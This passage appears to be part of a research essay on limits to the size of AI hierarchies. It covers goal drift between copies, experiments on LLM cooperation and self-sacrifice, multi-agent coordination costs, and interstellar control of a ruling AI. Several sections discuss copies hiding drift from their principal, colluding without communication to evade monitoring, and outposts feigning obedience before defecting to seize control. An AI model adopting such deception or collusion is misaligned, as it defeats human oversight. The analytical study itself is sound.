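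Copies may also disagree even if their goals haven't drifted. In December, the original may want to spend the budget on chips because it knows prices are about to rise, while the copy wants to spend it on security because it has found a serious flaw. If they still share the same goals, they should be able to agree once they compare what they know.

A saved version from January makes it easier to detect drift. The principal can give the January version and the December copy the same decisions and information, then compare their choices. If the December copy would choose differently in 1 percent of cases, about 300 tests give a 95 percent chance of finding a difference. The principal still has to judge whether the difference comes from drift or from better judgment. A copy that wanted to hide its drift would have an unusual advantage, because it could predict very well what the January version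 would do.

Drift is easy to reverse by restarting the January version, but this also erases a year of learning. Suppose a copy needs one day to relearn its job after each reset. On any day there is a 0.1 percent chance that it starts to drift, and each day of drift does as much harm as ten days of its work do good. If the principal resets it every T days, the average loss as a share of the copy's output is roughly

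1/T + 0.005T.

The loss is smallest, at about 14 percent, when the principal resets the copy every two weeks. With one reset a year, the expected harm would exceed the value of the copy's work. Resetting would therefore cause a very large loss in jobs that take months to learn. But the loss per copy doesn't depend on the number of copies, so regular resets reduce a hierarchy's output without limiting its size.

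None of these checks would correct a flaw already present in January. If the AI already had a goal its principal did not intend, accurate copying and regular resets would preserve it.

### Whether AIs must first solve alignment

The Inspecting Intelligence blog post *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* argues that AIs can get nearly all the value of coordination without solving the two central problems of alignment, which are shaping what a new mind wants and overseeing a mind more capable than oneself. It responds to a social media post that claimed, roughly, that an AI would have to solve alignment before it could coordinate many agents, because it would need to know which agents shared its goals and keep its subordinates loyal. If that were true, large AI hierarchies might arrive late, and people might be able to use the solution too.

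An AI that delegates to copies of itself doesn't have to train new minds or control agents more capable than itself. The copies may still diverge because they have different instructions and experiences, or because each prefers its own success, but according to the post, ordinary monitoring should deal with this. Unrelated AIs of similar ability could rely on reputation and legal institutions, as people do. They could also deposit money that they would lose by defecting, keep complete records of their actions, or prove cryptographically which program they are running.

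Only an AI that builds a stronger successor faces both problems, and an AI that simply follows instructions might build one without trying to solve them. According to the post, such AIs are at least as likely as AIs that want to preserve their own goals, though this view is described there as highly uncertain.

The reply convincingly explains why AIs could begin to coordinate without solving alignment. It gives less support to the claim that they would get nearly all the value, because it doesn't estimate how much an AI loses by doing without stronger or specially trained subordinates. If Hanson is right about specialists, the loss could be large. Monitoring copies may also be harder than the post suggests, because agents that reason alike can predict each other and so collude without communicating. A hierarchy of copies could also be very well coordinated and still pursue a goal that no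 human intended.

### Experiments with instances of one model

Each running copy of a language model is called an instance. If instances treated each other's success as their own, they should cooperate even without rewards for doing so. Tewolde and colleagues found no sign of this in ordinary social dilemmas, where all the recent models they tested, whatever their size, defected throughout.

Models often behave differently when told how similar their partner is to them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested nine models on a single-round prisoner's dilemma, giving each a score from 0 to 100 percent for its similarity to the other player. Six models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, with most of the change occurring by 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of trials at a score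 of 80 percent but never at 100 percent. Each result comes from only ten trials.

The models mostly gave selfish reasons for cooperating, so the results do not show that they shared a goal. They often reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues formalized this reasoning. In their model, an agent considering a change of strategy expects each of the others to make the same change with probability b. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that switches from cooperation to defection expects a payoff of 5(1 − b) + b, so it will keep cooperating if b is at least 0.5.

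In this model, exact copies (b = 1) always choose the best strategy that they could all follow together. A group of n agents that are only similar may do worse, but each agent loses at most a share 1 − b^(n−1) of the difference between its best and worst possible payoffs. If b is 0.99, this limit is 1 percent for two agents but 67 percent for 111, so small differences between copies could matter much more in a large hierarchy.

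The actual loss can be far smaller. In the earlier example where ten AIs contribute computing time to a pool that triples in value, each contributes as long as b is at least 0.26. With a hundred AIs, the threshold is 0.33, and it never rises above one third, however large the group. The models cooperated less than this calculation suggests, as Kundu and colleagues found cooperation much harder to achieve with more than two players. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so an agent might win their cooperation by falsely claiming to resemble them.

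Other experiments found that a partner's behavior can matter more than whether it is a copy. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with at least 32 billion parameters cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma, with copies of themselves and with each other. When one of them was paired with a model with 8 billion parameters, which usually defected, both ended up defecting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a 48-fold difference in cooperation between models, and the company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or generation. Cooperation in a hierarchy built from a single model would therefore depend heavily on which model the principal chose.

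Different models also seem to cooperate more when they are similar. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested 276 pairings of 23 models and found more cooperation between models that represent information in similar ways. In one of its games, a player guesses a word from a partner's hint, so some of the effect may come from understanding the partner better rather than from wanting to help it.

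Telling a model that it is playing against itself can increase or reduce cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 played 20 rounds in which each could put up to 10 points into a common pool. In some games, each was falsely told that its opponent was the same model. When both were instructed to put collective welfare first, this false claim reduced GPT-4o's average contribution by 2.3 points and Sonnet's by 0.4. When GPT-4o had selfish instructions and Sonnet had neutral ones, it led both to contribute over 2 points more. After the experimenters reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them every round, nearly all the differences shrank to less than one point.

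Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested a case closer to Shulman's superorganisms. They told each model that it had to earn credits to keep its instance running. In one test, the model could either earn the single credit it needed or accept shutdown so that another instance would receive 10,000 credits.

GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted shutdown if the prompt called the other instance its "continuation", but almost never if the prompt called it a "fork". Both prompts described the other instance as having the same weights and history, so whether the model accepted shutdown depended on that one word. The model valued credits for a continuation or a fork as highly as its own, and did the same for credits for a different model with similar goals.

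Claude Fable 5.1 was willing to accept shutdown for almost any other model, whether or not it was a copy. It also valued other models' credits as highly as its own. The main exception was a model that spent its spare resources on video games. When told that its reward would be its average credits over many simulated runs, Claude Fable 5.1 began to favor its copies over other models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 kept more for themselves when told the same thing.

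These results suggest that some models will give up resources and even accept shutdown for a copy, but this willingness is not yet stable. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes to the task description can drastically change the models' behavior. The environment was also obviously artificial, and no instance really lost anything.

Instances of one model can fail to help each other even when they have the same instructions and lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten instances of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by the others. All had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. An instance could send information without losing it, but earned nothing by doing so.

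To find out why groups did badly, Yadav and colleagues had software take over part of the work. In one version, the software made all the requests and the agents only answered them. In another, the software answered all the requests, and the agents only asked for information and submitted their work. The table shows completed tasks as a share of what perfect cooperation achieved.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
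|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The first three models could do the work, but often failed to send information that other instances needed. A small bonus for sharing information improved cooperation in models with this problem, but a group with a truly shared goal would not have needed one. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

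Instances of the same model also achieved different results. Yadav and colleagues measured inequality on a scale from 0, where every agent completes the same number of tasks, to 1, where a single agent completes them all. Inequality was 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.21 for o3 and 0.44 for GPT-4.1 mini. Some of it could come from luck, since the agents held different information and received random tasks, but perfect cooperation under the same rules produced an inequality of only 0.02. Identical models can therefore get different results within 20 rounds, although the experiment doesn't show whether their goals changed or whether the gap would keep growing over a year of separate work.

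## Costs of coordination when goals agree

Dai expected an organization of copies to grow very large because its members would have no conflicts of interest. Shah replied in the same forum discussion that conflicts of interest had not been his difficulty at the large companies where he had worked. Any plans those companies had were too large and complex for him to understand easily. Explaining a whole plan to everyone may take so much effort that it is more efficient to let even loyal employees understand only part of it.

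Dai answered with what Hanson calls the divisions model. Each division works like a separate company, and the chief executive only looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them, so nobody below the top has to understand the whole plan. Shah objected that competition shows which companies do a job badly, whereas the divisions of one company survive or fail together. Dai thought that headquarters could keep separate accounts and close any division that lost money. Shah pointed out that this would not help if the division had become the only supplier of what it made.

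By the end of the exchange, Shah had come to think that conflicts of interest harm organizations considerably more than other problems do. Dai was less certain than he sounded in his original post, because Hanson had told him that agents with identical values might still coordinate poorly. Neither had measurements. Economists and computer scientists have since studied several other problems separately, including duplicated work, disagreement about the facts, and misunderstood instructions.

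### Planning time at the top

*Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) models an organization in which everyone wants to minimize the total cost. The only problem is that people who divide a job may do parts of it twice. If a manager splits a job of size M among s subordinates and spends t hours coordinating them, the subordinates do M × D(s, t) of work, where D is at least 1 and falls as t increases. If D is 1.1 in each of two layers, the workers at the bottom do 21 percent more work than necessary.

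Suppose the hierarchy of 111 AIs has a task that would take 1,000 hours without duplication, or ten hours for each of the 100 AIs at the bottom. Suppose also that D = 1 + 1/t, so a manager that plans for ten hours leaves 10 percent of duplicated work. If the top AI plans for t₁ hours and each of the ten middle AIs for t₂ hours, all the agents together spend

1,000(1 + 1/t₁)(1 + 1/t₂) + t₁ + 10t₂ hours.

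Planning by the top AI and planning by the ten middle AIs both reduce the work of all 100 AIs at the bottom. But an extra hour of planning by each AI in a layer takes one hour in total at the top and ten in the middle, so the top AI should plan for longer.

This changes if only speed matters. The ten middle AIs plan at the same time, so an extra hour of planning in either layer delays the work by one hour. Both layers should therefore plan for the same amount of time.

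| Aim | Top AI plans for | Each middle AI plans for | Total hours, all agents | Time until the task is finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest total hours | 33.1 hours | 10.1 hours | 1,266 | 54.6 hours |
| Earliest finish | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours | 1,677 | 23.5 hours |

Patacconi proves more generally that, under one condition, the span of control narrows towards the top when managers can also choose how many subordinates to have. A narrower span at the top requires fewer managers. To direct 100 workers, the top AI needs five managers if each has 20 workers, but 20 managers if each has five.

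The condition is that extra planning must not reduce work by a larger percentage in a big team than in a small one, and it may not hold. If every added subordinate creates the same amount of overlap, so that D = 1 + (s − 1)/t, then planning for 20 hours instead of ten reduces the work by about 5 percent with two subordinates and by 25 percent with eleven. A junior manager with many subordinates might then have reason to plan for longer than its superior.

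The evidence from human organizations mostly fits the model. Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, cites a 1965 study in which the share of managers who mainly plan or coordinate rose from the lower to the middle level and again to the top. In the production departments of American and Canadian oil refineries, spans of control narrowed from foremen to general foremen and again to superintendents. Armies have more uniform spans, which would make sense if speed matters more to them than pay. But senior managers may also have narrow spans because their subordinates do very different jobs, a factor the model leaves out.

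To see whether this kind of loss limits the size of a hierarchy, we can extend the example to seven layers, with a million AIs at the bottom and ten million hours of work. Under the most efficient plan, about 15 percent of the work is duplicated, compared with 13 percent in the small hierarchy. Duplication hardly grows because the upper layers plan for much longer, and their planning is spread over far more work. But the top AI would plan for about 3,400 hours, or 20 weeks, before the layer below could start.

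If only speed mattered, each manager would plan for five hours and the whole task would take about 60 hours, but the AIs at the bottom would do three times the necessary work. So coordination does not limit the size of the hierarchy in this example, though it makes a very large one either slow or wasteful. The formula also underestimates how hard large hierarchies are to coordinate, because it assumes a task of ten million hours is no harder to divide well than one of 1,000 hours.

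Urgency can also change the number of layers. In earlier models, organizations delegated only to save time, so greater urgency led to more layers. Patacconi found that greater urgency can instead lead to fewer layers when specializing makes workers much more productive. In 2002, General Electric's chief executive removed a layer so that the heads of four financial businesses reported directly to him, and he gave speed as the reason. Copies of one AI may gain less from specialization than people do, so the earlier models could describe them better.

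### What agents with good intentions can still get wrong

Sourbut and colleagues used a model of two self-driving cars to show that loyal agents can get in each other's way. They also measured the principals' loss as welfare regret, which is the best total payoff the principals could have had minus the total they get.

In one example, two groups of prehistoric hunters share all their food. If both gather fruit, the result is worth 2. If both hunt a mammoth, the result is worth 10, but if only one group hunts, it catches nothing and the result is worth 1. Both groups want the mammoth, but each should gather fruit if it expects the other to do so. If both gather, the regret is 10 − 2 = 8.

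If the groups send robots that coordinate perfectly but prefer fruit to meat, the robots gather fruit and the regret is again 8. Agents can have the right goal or the ability to cooperate without having the other, and neither alone guarantees a good result.

If each agent chooses well given its own goal, the principals' loss has an upper bound with three terms:

principals' regret ≤ cooperation term + alignment term + calibration term.

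- The cooperation term is the agents' own regret, meaning how far they fall short of the best total according to their own goals.
- The alignment term adds up the distances between each agent's goal and its principal's goal. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes nothing about what an agent prefers, so Sourbut and colleagues convert all goals to a standard scale before comparing them.
- The calibration term measures whether the agents give each principal the right weight when they compromise.

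Calibration is the least familiar of these. Suppose one plan gives the first principal 6 and the second nothing, while another gives each of them 4, for a higher total. If the agents give the first principal's payoff three times the weight of the second's, they compare 18 with 16 and choose the first plan, at a loss of 2. This loss occurs even though each agent is faithful to its own principal and the two agents cooperate perfectly by their own standard.

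Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of the three can fail while the other two are perfect, so good results are guaranteed only when all three terms are small. The actual loss came close to the bound in some simulated games, so the bound isn't just a very cautious estimate.

If every agent in a hierarchy wants exactly what the top principal wants, the alignment and calibration terms are zero, and the whole loss comes from failures to cooperate. We can't tell from the bound how this cooperation term changes as the hierarchy grows. Calculating the term also requires the best possible result, which the principal of a complex task usually doesn't know.

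### How many messages agreement takes

Agents with a shared goal may still disagree about how well a plan would serve it. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculated how many messages they need to settle such disagreements if they are fully rational, have unlimited computing power and want to cooperate. In his model, agents agree once their estimates of a plan's value differ by at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With N agents and M tasks, each of which can be in S different states, his method needs at most

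MN²S + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages, apart from constant factors. Twenty yes-or-no facts already produce about a million states. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first part of the formula by four and the second by 128. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, from which he concludes that no other method would make agreement cheap for very large numbers of tasks or agents.

A hierarchy avoids much of this communication. The formula requires every pair of agents to agree, and 111 agents form 6,105 pairs, but a hierarchy of that size has only 110 links between supervisors and subordinates. A middle AI and a distant worker don't need to resolve a disagreement about something that affects neither one's job.

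The number of messages needed to reach agreement might also limit a hierarchy of copies of one AI less than it limits a company, because two copies start with much more similar beliefs than two people do. Nayebi assumes that agents start with different beliefs about how likely each state is. He cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents who start with the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are and even if they have since learned different things. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 1,000 messages before constant factors. Nayebi's formula gives more than a million for agents with different starting beliefs and 20 yes-or-no facts.

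### Errors passed down a chain

A subordinate can also misunderstand what its principal wants. Suppose each handover from one agent to the next loses 3 percent of the intent that reaches it. Five handovers then preserve 0.97⁵, or 85.9 percent, of the original intent and lose 14.1 percent. Ten handovers lose 26.3 percent. Losses compound in the same way in Williamson's model of control loss, but here they all come from honest misunderstanding.

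Checks that catch and correct nine errors in ten would cut the loss per handover to 0.3 percent, so ten handovers would lose about 3 percent. The number of handovers also grows slowly with the size of a hierarchy. With a span of ten, an instruction reaches a million AIs at the bottom after six handovers, which lose 16.7 percent without checks. With a span of 100, it takes three handovers, which lose 8.7 percent without checks.

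These figures assume that errors are independent. Each handover loses the same share of whatever is left, regardless of what earlier agents got wrong, and a check is equally likely to catch any error. If all the agents misread the same ambiguous 3 percent of an instruction, the total loss after ten handovers is only 3 percent, because each agent loses the same part. The loss is more than 26.3 percent if one misunderstanding makes the next more likely.

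Checks can also be weaker when the checker tends to make the same errors as the agent it checks, as an AI checking a copy of itself may. Suppose such a checker misses half of the errors, because it would have made them itself, and catches nine in ten of the rest. Each handover then loses 1.65 percent, and ten handovers lose about 15 percent instead of 3 percent. A different model might therefore be a better checker, even if it is somewhat less capable.

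Agents may also pass on an instruction that they should have questioned. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that people follow without thinking about them. Current AI systems mostly comply with anything that breaks no clear rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through every agent in a long chain. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when an instruction is permitted but ambiguous. They also warn that an AI may hesitate to challenge its superior, as junior pilots and doctors sometimes do. A capable AI may also overestimate its subordinates, they warn, and give them tasks that are too hard.

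*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which a team of AI agents, working in sequence, arrived at a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Asking agents to criticize each other did not reliably solve the problem. In another case, their criticism led the team to drop a correct minority view.

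Checking every handover would still miss some failures. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), accidents can result from how components interact even when each works as designed, so someone also has to check the whole system. With the two self-driving cars, for example, an inspector who looked at either car alone would find that it had chosen the faster road. A hierarchy therefore needs a test of the final result as well as checks between layers, and whoever runs the test has to know what the top principal originally wanted.

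### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of tasks. They used nine language models, the newest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and organized the teams in four ways:

- Independent agents worked separately, and software joined their answers together without comparing them.
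- In a centralized team, a supervisor divided the task and combined the results.
- In a decentralized team, all the agents discussed the task with each other.
- A hybrid team had a supervisor and also allowed some direct discussion.

The table shows a single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate for two of the four kinds of team. A change of +50 percent, for example, would raise a success rate of 30 percent to 45 percent.

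| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralized teams did best in web research and office work, with gains of 9.2 and 5.6 percent. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent, but using a team made a very large difference in particular cases.

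The financial task was easy to divide. One agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the supervisor combined their findings. In the video game *Minecraft*, the agents had to craft objects by following steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The extra messages took up computing time that the team needed for the task.

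Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. As models improve, they should pass this level on more existing tasks, and teams will be less useful for those. But people also give better models harder tasks, so teams may remain useful. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results not used to fit it, though it identified the best structure in 87 percent of those cases.

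A supervisor seems to prevent wasted work more reliably than it prevents failure. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work came from coordination errors, on a scale where a single agent scores 1. Independent agents scored 17.2 and centralized teams 4.4. But the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents. Once the statistical model controlled for other factors, the estimate of extra work no longer predicted success.

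These experiments are only weak evidence about limits on size. No team had more than four agents, and each team divided among its members the same total computing power that its single-agent competitor had. The results therefore show whether dividing a fixed amount of computing power helps, whereas a growing hierarchy adds computing power with every agent. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends comparing designs that differ by one agent, to see whether the benefits of adding that agent outweigh the drawbacks. Repeating that comparison with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would come closer to testing the limit.

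*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from a 1975 book by Frederick Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. In the paper's experiments, teams of AI agents built applications, and the experimenters counted the tokens (short pieces of text that language models read and write) they used. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose in larger teams because each agent used more tokens to coordinate.

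Eight agents isn't necessarily the best team size. Smaller teams used fewer tokens, while larger ones might have finished sooner or produced better work. The turning point may also depend on how many separate parts an application has, since a larger project could keep more agents busy before they began to interfere with each other.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of failure in 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems. The systems failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks. Human experts defined 14 kinds of failure from a sample of the records, and a language model then labeled all the records.

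| Where the failure arose | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Design of the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop | 44.2% |
| Dealings between agents, such as withholding or ignoring information | 32.3% |
| Checking of the result | 23.5% |

In one record, a supervisor told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The agent had read that the username should be a phone number but reported only that the login had failed. The supervisor did not ask why, and the two repeated the attempt until the task failed, although neither had anything to gain from the failure.

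Some failures were easy to prevent. In a system that imitates a software company, for example, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 percent. Cemri and colleagues still think that reliable teams will often need a new design, not just individual repairs.

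Most of these records come from GPT-4o and other older models, and part of the problem was that the models were weak. *MASLab* (2025) reports that when AgentVerse, a different multi-agent system, ran on a small model, 57 percent of its failures on math problems were answers in the wrong format. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but unclear roles and missing checks are the designer's mistakes and could persist.

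Researchers also can't easily tell which of these behaviors cause failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, classifies errors only in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, and agents may ignore each other just as often in discussions that reach the right one. To find out, researchers would have to correct one kind of error at a time and see whether results improve, as Cemri and colleagues did with the chief executive.

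### Whether AI favors larger organizations

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power, which accounts for better software as well as more and better hardware, grows about tenfold each year. If that continued for ten years, people could run more than eight billion AIs for each one they can run now. The paper names very large groups of agents as one of four ways AI might surpass large human organizations. Such groups could do so only if the benefits of size outweighed the costs of coordination.

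There is a strong argument that AI will reduce those costs. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can record much of what only local people used to know and can process far more information in one place. They therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

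Coordinating through a central headquarters also takes fewer links. If 100 managers all deal directly with each other, they need 4,950 links, but if each deals only with headquarters, they need 100. Headquarters can also enforce agreements more easily than any one manager, because it can cut a manager off from the whole network.

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, headquarters can coordinate at most K of N local businesses. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and a manager who works without headquarters can obtain a share α of the uncoordinated value. Central ownership is better for the firm if

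λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

Suppose there are 100 businesses and α is 0.2. If headquarters can coordinate only ten of them, central ownership is sure to be better when coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 12. This threshold falls to 2.4 if headquarters can coordinate 50 businesses, and to 1.2 if it can coordinate all 100. Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

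In the model, local ownership is sometimes better because managers work harder to improve a business they own. An AI that shares the goal of headquarters would not need this motive. In a hierarchy of such AIs, the only remaining drawback of central control is the limit on how much headquarters can process, so the argument for central control is even stronger than in a firm run by people.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their argument with examples from retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to bake and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, a satellite network connected all of Walmart's stores to headquarters, where managers decided what each store would stock. Single-store businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007.

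Computers helped some firms make more decisions centrally, but these examples are much older than today's AI, and chain stores also grew for other reasons, such as their power to negotiate low prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge several forces that work against centralization. People may remain better at handling rare cases and reading faces, the law may require a human decision, and local decisions can be an advantage in turbulent times.

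They also cite Cemri and colleagues' finding that teams of agents often do no better than one agent. They take it as a sign that one strong AI with good tools may replace a team, which would favor central control. If so, high coordination costs could make hierarchies smaller without reducing what the AI at the top controls, because it would do more of the work itself.

For tasks too large for one agent, much depends on the ratio N/K in the formula. AI increases K, the number of units that headquarters can coordinate. But it may also increase N, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that machines multiply the number of situations that other machines have to consider. If an AI needs one percent as long to read and answer a report as a subordinate needs to do the work behind it, it can direct 100 subordinates. If every AI becomes twice as fast, it can still direct only 100, because the reports arrive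 twice as often. To direct more, it would need shorter reports, subordinates that need less guidance, or a speed advantage over them.

An AI at the top can therefore send messages to every member of a large hierarchy much more easily than it can take in their reports. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, models in 2025 could read up to about a million tokens at once. Divided among 10,000 subordinates, that is 100 tokens each, or a short paragraph. The top AI could look up details only when it needed them, but it would first have to know which subordinate had something important to report. It could also have copies of itself read the reports in full, but those copies would have to summarize them for the top AI and would thus become a new middle layer.

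## Distance, delay and the largest possible hierarchy

Even an AI that could read every report in full would have to wait for the reports to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so if a hierarchy spreads out far enough, some of its members will act long before their principal can know what they did. Whether this delay limits the hierarchy's size depends on how much harm a member could do in the meantime.

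The largest hierarchy anyone has proposed is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says this authority can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a very powerful AI. A singleton could enforce only a few rules and otherwise leave its inhabitants to pursue their own goals.

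By this definition, a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth. A singleton that founds a colony it cannot control may therefore stop being a singleton. But the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect each other.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. That trend took place on one planet, so it is weak evidence of how far a singleton could extend beyond Earth.

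### How long a signal takes

Light travels about 300,000 km in a second, so the delay rarely matters on Earth. A signal to Mars takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the planets are, and The Space Review points out that emergency response and legal decisions would have to work around that delay. A signal to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than four years.

| Signal from Earth to | One-way delay | As it would seem to an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person |
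|---|---|---|
| The opposite side of Earth | 0.07 seconds | 1 minute |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Mars | 4 to 24 minutes | 3 to 17 days |
| Neptune | about 4 hours | about 6 months |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years |

The last column illustrates a point from Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999). The faster a system thinks, the longer the delays between its parts seem to it, so it has to be compact or do without long-range communication.

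A single mind may have to be very compact. According to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, signals in the human brain take up to 100 milliseconds and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the slowest signals take about as long as ten firings. A computer whose parts completed a step every microsecond would have the same ratio if it were 3 km wide.

A hierarchy can be much larger than this because its members don't need to be as closely connected as the parts of a brain. They only need to do what the principal wants while they wait for its next message.

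### Why a ruling AI might stay close to home

Most of the debate about whether an AI could safely expand takes place in forum posts, few of which contain a formal model. *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, one of the more detailed discussions, began as a question on a website about inventing fictional worlds. It describes a hypothetical AI, called the Ruler, that already controls its home civilization.

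The Ruler can't direct work in another star system by remote control, so it has to send agents that decide for themselves. The larger and more complex the work, the more freedom they need. The Ruler could send agents less capable than itself, but any agent able to run a planet might also be able to build something more capable. An enemy could jam the signals between the Ruler and an agent, leaving the agent to make its most important decisions alone. The Ruler may have to wait hundreds of millions of years to gain from expansion, and it could lose everything it has. So it stays within the region it can watch directly and stops everyone else from leaving that region.

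*Rogue ASI Can’t Stay Aligned to Itself* adds the danger of collusion. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) A supervisor that defects may bring all its subordinates with it. The top AI could avoid this by supervising every agent itself, but it would then have less capacity for other work, including its own defense. Conspirators could pretend to obey until they were ready, then use the signal delay to win before the top AI could react.

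Hanson reaches a similar conclusion about governments in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a blog post that offers the idea partly as material for stories. He supposes that a future world government manages population growth, economic competition and changes in values. An independent colony could abandon all these policies, and its descendants could spread and outcompete everyone else. A single lasting failure of control could undo all the government's successes, and the risk grows with the number of colonies, the distance between them and the power of their technology. Hanson expects the government might ban interstellar colonization.

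A ban on colonization has the same weakness. A reader of Hanson's post objects that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea, and this ban would have to hold forever without a single escape. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) argues that if some colonists do get away, selection may eventually determine how they behave. The colonists at the frontier will be those who spread quickly, whatever the government at home wanted. Staying home reduces the number of agents a ruler has to trust, but the ruler still needs near-perfect control.

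Scholars have debated the political side at greater length. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space could lead to war between planets and totalitarian government. Crawford replies in *Brightening the Skies* that these risks are serious but that people can reduce them.

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) gives reasons for a civilization to stay compact that don't depend on disloyalty. He compares an "empire-state", which spreads through the galaxy, with a "city-state", which stays around one star or a few and makes the best use of what it has. Beyond some size, he argues, signal delays, limited bandwidth and noise make a civilization less efficient. It also has less need to expand than it might seem, because nuclear fusion turns less than 1 percent of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of a dead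 star holds at least ten times as much.

Ćirković also expects advanced civilizations to lose the desire to spread, because that desire comes from biological evolution. This is less convincing, because an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible would have a use for every star it could reach, without any biological urge. He counts the absence of visible galactic empires as weak support for his view, but we would also see none if there were no other civilizations.

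### Copies, guards and neighbors

A critic in the discussion of *Rogue ASI Can’t Stay Aligned to Itself* thinks a capable AI could manage the risk of defection fairly easily. It could send an exact copy of itself to each star, with simpler machines to do the work. For lesser jobs, it could strip a copy down to the abilities needed, test it thoroughly, and send several that watch each other. If an outpost defected anyway, loyal outposts would surround it, so the ruling AI would lose one star system, or at worst part of the frontier.

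The post's answer is that this would work nearly every time, but not every time. The copies could come to disagree, like the two in the earlier example that worked apart for a year. One might conclude that it had a better way to pursue the shared goal, and might persuade others. Fighting a defector would also divert resources from supervision and give other outposts a chance to rebel, so one defection could lead to many more.

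How well neighbors could contain a defector depends on how much warning they get. Suppose an outpost defects and launches a fleet at a neighbor four light-years away. If the fleet travels at half the speed of light, it arrives after eight years, but the neighbor sees the launch after four and has four years to prepare. If the fleet travels at 99 percent of the speed of light, the neighbor has about two weeks, and a weapon that travels at the speed of light arrives without warning.

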